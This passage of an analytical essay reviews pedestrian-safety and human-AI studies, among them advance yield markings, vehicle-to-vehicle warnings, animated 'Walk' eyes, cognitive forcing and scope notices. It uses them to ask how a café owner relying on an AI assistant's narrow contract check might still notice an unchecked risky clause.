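Fisher and colleagues also tested a scenario closer to a multiple-threat collision, in which a pedestrian walked out in front of a truck that had stopped for them. In the simulator, 64.3 percent of drivers with ordinary lines hit the pedestrian, compared with 25 percent of those with advance markings. These percentages appear to be 9 of 14 drivers and 3 of 12, in which case the difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.06).

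All of this evidence concerns drivers or near misses. It is good evidence that a blocked view contributes to the danger, but it doesn't show whether pedestrians began to notice the second car.

Some drivers in the simulators avoided the pedestrian only by braking or swerving at the last moment. In the phone-task experiment, the advance markings group had more near crashes than the other group (9 versus 4), partly because drivers who would otherwise have hit the pedestrian narrowly avoided doing so. Fisher and Garay-Vega worry that sudden braking could cause more rear-end collisions.

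### Later crash estimates

The National Academies' *Crash Modification Factor Development for Pedestrian Treatments* examined crashes at 69 sites before and after cities installed advance yield or stop markings with signs. Cities may choose a site after an unusually bad year, and its crashes would then tend to fall anyway. To allow for this, the researchers used similar untreated sites to estimate how many crashes to expect without the markings. They expected about 32 pedestrian crashes and found 21, a reduction of 36 percent after a small statistical correction (p = 0.031). Rear-end and sideswipe crashes were 20 percent below the expected number, which is some evidence that the markings did not increase crashes from sudden braking.

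A second analysis compared sites with and without the markings. It estimated a reduction in pedestrian crashes of only 14 percent, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66). The National Academies recommend assuming a 25 percent reduction, midway between the two estimates. Their standard error implies a 95 percent interval from about 70 percent fewer crashes to 20 percent more.

Neither analysis counts multiple-threat collisions separately. In the federal crosswalk study, these made up about 22 percent of crashes at marked crossings on roads with three or more lanes. If the share was similar at these 69 sites, preventing all of them would reduce pedestrian crashes by about 22 percent. In that case, either the markings also prevent other crashes, perhaps because more drivers yield, or the estimated reduction of 36 percent is too high.

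### Cars that warn each other

The stopped car often has a good view of the pedestrian and could share what it sees with the car behind. In *V2V-based Collision-avoidance Decision Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles Interacting with Fully Occluded Pedestrians*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2023) simulated this on a four-lane road without a crosswalk. When the first car detected a pedestrian, it sent the pedestrian's position and speed to an automated car in the next lane. That car calculated the time until a collision and began to brake if the time was 10 seconds or less, braking harder as it got shorter. At six seconds, the car used 40 percent of full braking pressure.

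The second car avoided a collision at every speed tested when it received the warning, but hit the pedestrian at speeds of 15 miles per hour and above when it did not. At 30 miles per hour, the warning arrived about nine seconds before the car's own sensors would have detected anyone.

The test was set up in ways that favor the warnings. Without them, the car traveling at 30 miles per hour detected the pedestrian less than a tenth of a second before impact, compared with 1.7 seconds in the minivan example. Zou and colleagues also assumed that every sensor worked and tested only situations in which a warned car could avoid the collision. On a real road, both cars would need the equipment, and the first car would have to recognize the pedestrian.

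In the simulation, the second car can prevent the collision even if the pedestrian misunderstands the first car's stop. Interconnected displays also share information between cars, but the pedestrian still has to interpret it. A similar measure for the café owner would be a second person or program that receives the contract before she signs, with a note that the assistant has checked only the payment terms. That might protect her from clause 11, but its success would not explain why she overlooked the clause.

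### A reminder beside the "Walk" signal

A "Walk" signal accurately shows when pedestrians may cross an intersection, but it doesn't cover drivers who may still be turning into their path. Van Houten and Malenfant report that pedestrians looked least often for cars that began their turn behind them, and that conflicts were more common where people looked less. They also cite a 1977 study in which people searched more while crossing against "Don't Walk" than on "Walk". But people crossing against the signal have more traffic to worry about, so the "Walk" signal may not be why the others searched less.

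Van Houten, Malenfant and colleagues added a pair of animated eyes, which looked from side to side, to the "Walk" signal at two intersections. Observers recorded whether pedestrians turned their heads toward each possible source of turning traffic in the three seconds before entering its path. The researchers first installed the new signal without the eyes, and this made no difference. When they switched the eyes on at the start of the "Walk" phase, pedestrians looked more often. Among those who set off early in that phase, conflicts fell from 2.7 to 0.5 per 100 crossings.

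This is the most relevant test of a countermeasure here, because the signal was correct and the reminder concerned a risk it didn't cover. Pedestrians could see the turning cars if they turned their heads, and conflicts fell as more people did so. The main problem was therefore probably that people weren't looking, not that they looked at a car and failed to notice it. But a reminder to look could help both someone who thinks "Walk" covers turning cars and someone who knows it doesn't but has stopped searching. Everyone surveyed understood the eyes as a reminder to look, but to tell these two cases apart, researchers would also have to ask people, before they saw the eyes, what they thought "Walk" covered.

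The timing of the eyes mattered. In the first version, they appeared alone for 2.5 seconds, and most people waited for the usual walking figure, which left them less time to cross. Showing both symbols together removed the delay and kept the benefit. Having the eyes reappear every 9.5 seconds also protected people who set off later in the phase. An AI assistant's reminder might likewise work better if it appears when the café owner is about to sign than on the day she first opens the program.

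Van Houten and Malenfant report that signs, painted messages and recorded announcements reminding people about turning vehicles had some benefits that lasted up to three years.

Giving pedestrians more information about the signal was less useful. Researchers in Quebec added a countdown of the seconds left to cross, which gave no information about turning cars. Pedestrians felt safer, but conflicts fell by a similar amount at intersections without the countdown. Van Houten and Malenfant suggest that the extra confidence might even make people look for cars less.

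### Making a judgment before seeing the AI's result

According to Karraz and Shahin, Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing significantly reduced excessive reliance on AI recommendations without making decisions less accurate. That result concerns people accepting advice they should have rejected, so it doesn't show whether forcing helps when the advice is correct but doesn't cover the danger.

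Karraz and Shahin object that forcing can't work when the system is silent. Their objection applies to rules that only a flag triggers, like the one in their radiology example. Such a rule could make the problem worse, because a request for an assessment would reveal that the software had found something, so the absence of a request would become another all-clear.

Requiring an assessment of every film would avoid this but take more time. With the figures from the earlier nodule example, the software would flag about 143 of 1,000 films and clear 857, two or three of which would contain a nodule. If a written assessment takes one minute, assessing only the flagged films takes about 2.4 hours and assessing all of them takes almost 17. The extra 14 hours could prevent at most two or three nodules from being overlooked.

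The extra time might be easier to justify if the assessment covered the whole film. Suppose 17 of the cleared films also show a broken rib, and that seeing "no findings" first makes radiologists miss 40 percent of these fractures instead of 30 percent. Assessing every film before seeing that message would then also catch about two more fractures, if radiologists had to record any abnormality on the form, not just nodules.

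The choice of question matters just as much for the café owner. If the assistant first asks how long she has to pay, she will look for clause 6 and may stop there. If it asks what in the contract could cost her money, she has to read all twelve pages. She would then probably find clause 11, but she may have used the assistant to avoid that much reading.

If a test found that forcing helps people notice unflagged risks, this would suggest that seeing the signal too early does harm. It wouldn't identify the mechanism, because a signal that people haven't seen yet can't distract them, mislead them about its scope or end their search.

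### Telling users about system errors

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested warnings in a simulated hiring task. Participants selected applicants using an AI-based dashboard that sometimes made mistakes. Some received only general information about the system. Others also learned that it could make errors, or that they were responsible for the decision.

People who knew about possible errors checked the information more thoroughly and rated their own decisions more highly. Stressing responsibility had no such effect, although Kupfer and colleagues had expected it to. People who checked more also selected more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and careful people may do both whatever they are told.

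Kupfer and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which people experienced an automated system's errors during training and then relied on it less. In a flight simulation, people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who were only prompted to verify it. Having two people in the crew didn't help.

All of these studies concern the system's mistakes. A warning about errors might make the café owner suspicious enough to read beyond clause 6, but it doesn't point her to clause 11.

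In Yeh and Wickens's 2001 study, suspicion seemed to spread this way among the people with unreliable cues. But they had seen the cues fail, which may have a stronger effect than a written warning. Distrust may also lead people to ignore a good system when it is right.

Researchers could test whether a warning about system errors helps people notice problems that the hiring dashboard doesn't assess. They could add such a problem, for example a forged certificate, to the file of an applicant whom the dashboard correctly ranks first, then compare how many people notice it with and without the warning.

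### Stating what the system didn't check

A statement of scope should help people who overestimate what an answer covers. It wouldn't have to convince them completely, since in the earlier calculation a little doubt about scope was enough to make looking worthwhile.

The two-lane crossing experiment, which tested a risk outside the signal's scope, provides indirect support for more precise wording. "Braking", which describes one car, misled fewer people about the far lane than "Walk" did. But more precise wording can also reassure people. In the browser padlock survey, people became more willing to buy after reading that their connection was secure, although a secure connection doesn't show that the shop is honest.

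An experiment that adds "I looked only at the payment terms" to some answers could also test a more specific statement, "I did not check who pays if a customer sues". If only the specific statement helped people find clause 11, they probably understood what the assistant had checked but had stopped searching and needed a reminder of where to look.

The specific statement is harder to provide, because the assistant would have to identify which unchecked risks matter. If it could do that, it could often read the clause and report the problem. Listing every topic it hadn't checked would produce a long notice that many people would skip. Only 5 percent of the contracts in the café example have a dangerous clause, so even with a short notice about indemnities, the owner would usually find no problem and might stop looking.

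### Expressing uncertainty

Notices about uncertainty can help with a different problem, answers that are likely to be wrong, as "I'm not sure, but..." did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. When the answer is correct and the evidence is clear, an accurate notice would show high confidence. The café owner's assistant could truthfully say it was 99 percent sure about the thirty days, which might reassure her even more about the contract. Partial highlighting carries a similar risk if people assume that unmarked text has been checked.

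A general caution might work better than a number. Van Houten and Malenfant describe a 1984 study in which a signal reading "Walk With Care" markedly reduced conflicts with turning vehicles at four intersections. The message didn't mention turning cars, so people didn't need to know exactly what the signal had left out. But pedestrians already know that cars are dangerous and can check for them with a glance, whereas an instruction to "read the contract with care" is less helpful to someone who has never heard of an indemnity.

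People can also rely on uncertainty notices instead of checking for themselves, as they seem to have done with the scores for each step of reasoning in the experiment with medical questions. That experiment measured how people handled right and wrong answers, but not whether they noticed a separate danger.

### Checklists

A checklist could protect people who know what an answer covers but stop searching once they have it. If the café owner has to check payment, indemnities, renewal and cancellation before she signs, the assistant's answer lets her tick off only one of them.

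The best support comes from the study by Williams and colleagues, in which far fewer radiologists missed the breast mass when their task was broader than finding lung nodules. But a broader task isn't the same as a checklist, and the study didn't involve an AI system.

Checklists take time, and people may tick items without checking them properly. A completed checklist is also a reassuring signal that covers only some risks. If the café owner's list leaves out exclusivity, she may sign a contract that forbids her to buy from anyone else and feel safer than she would have without the list. A fair test would therefore use a contract with one dangerous clause that the list covers and one that it doesn't, and compare how often people find each clause with and without the list.
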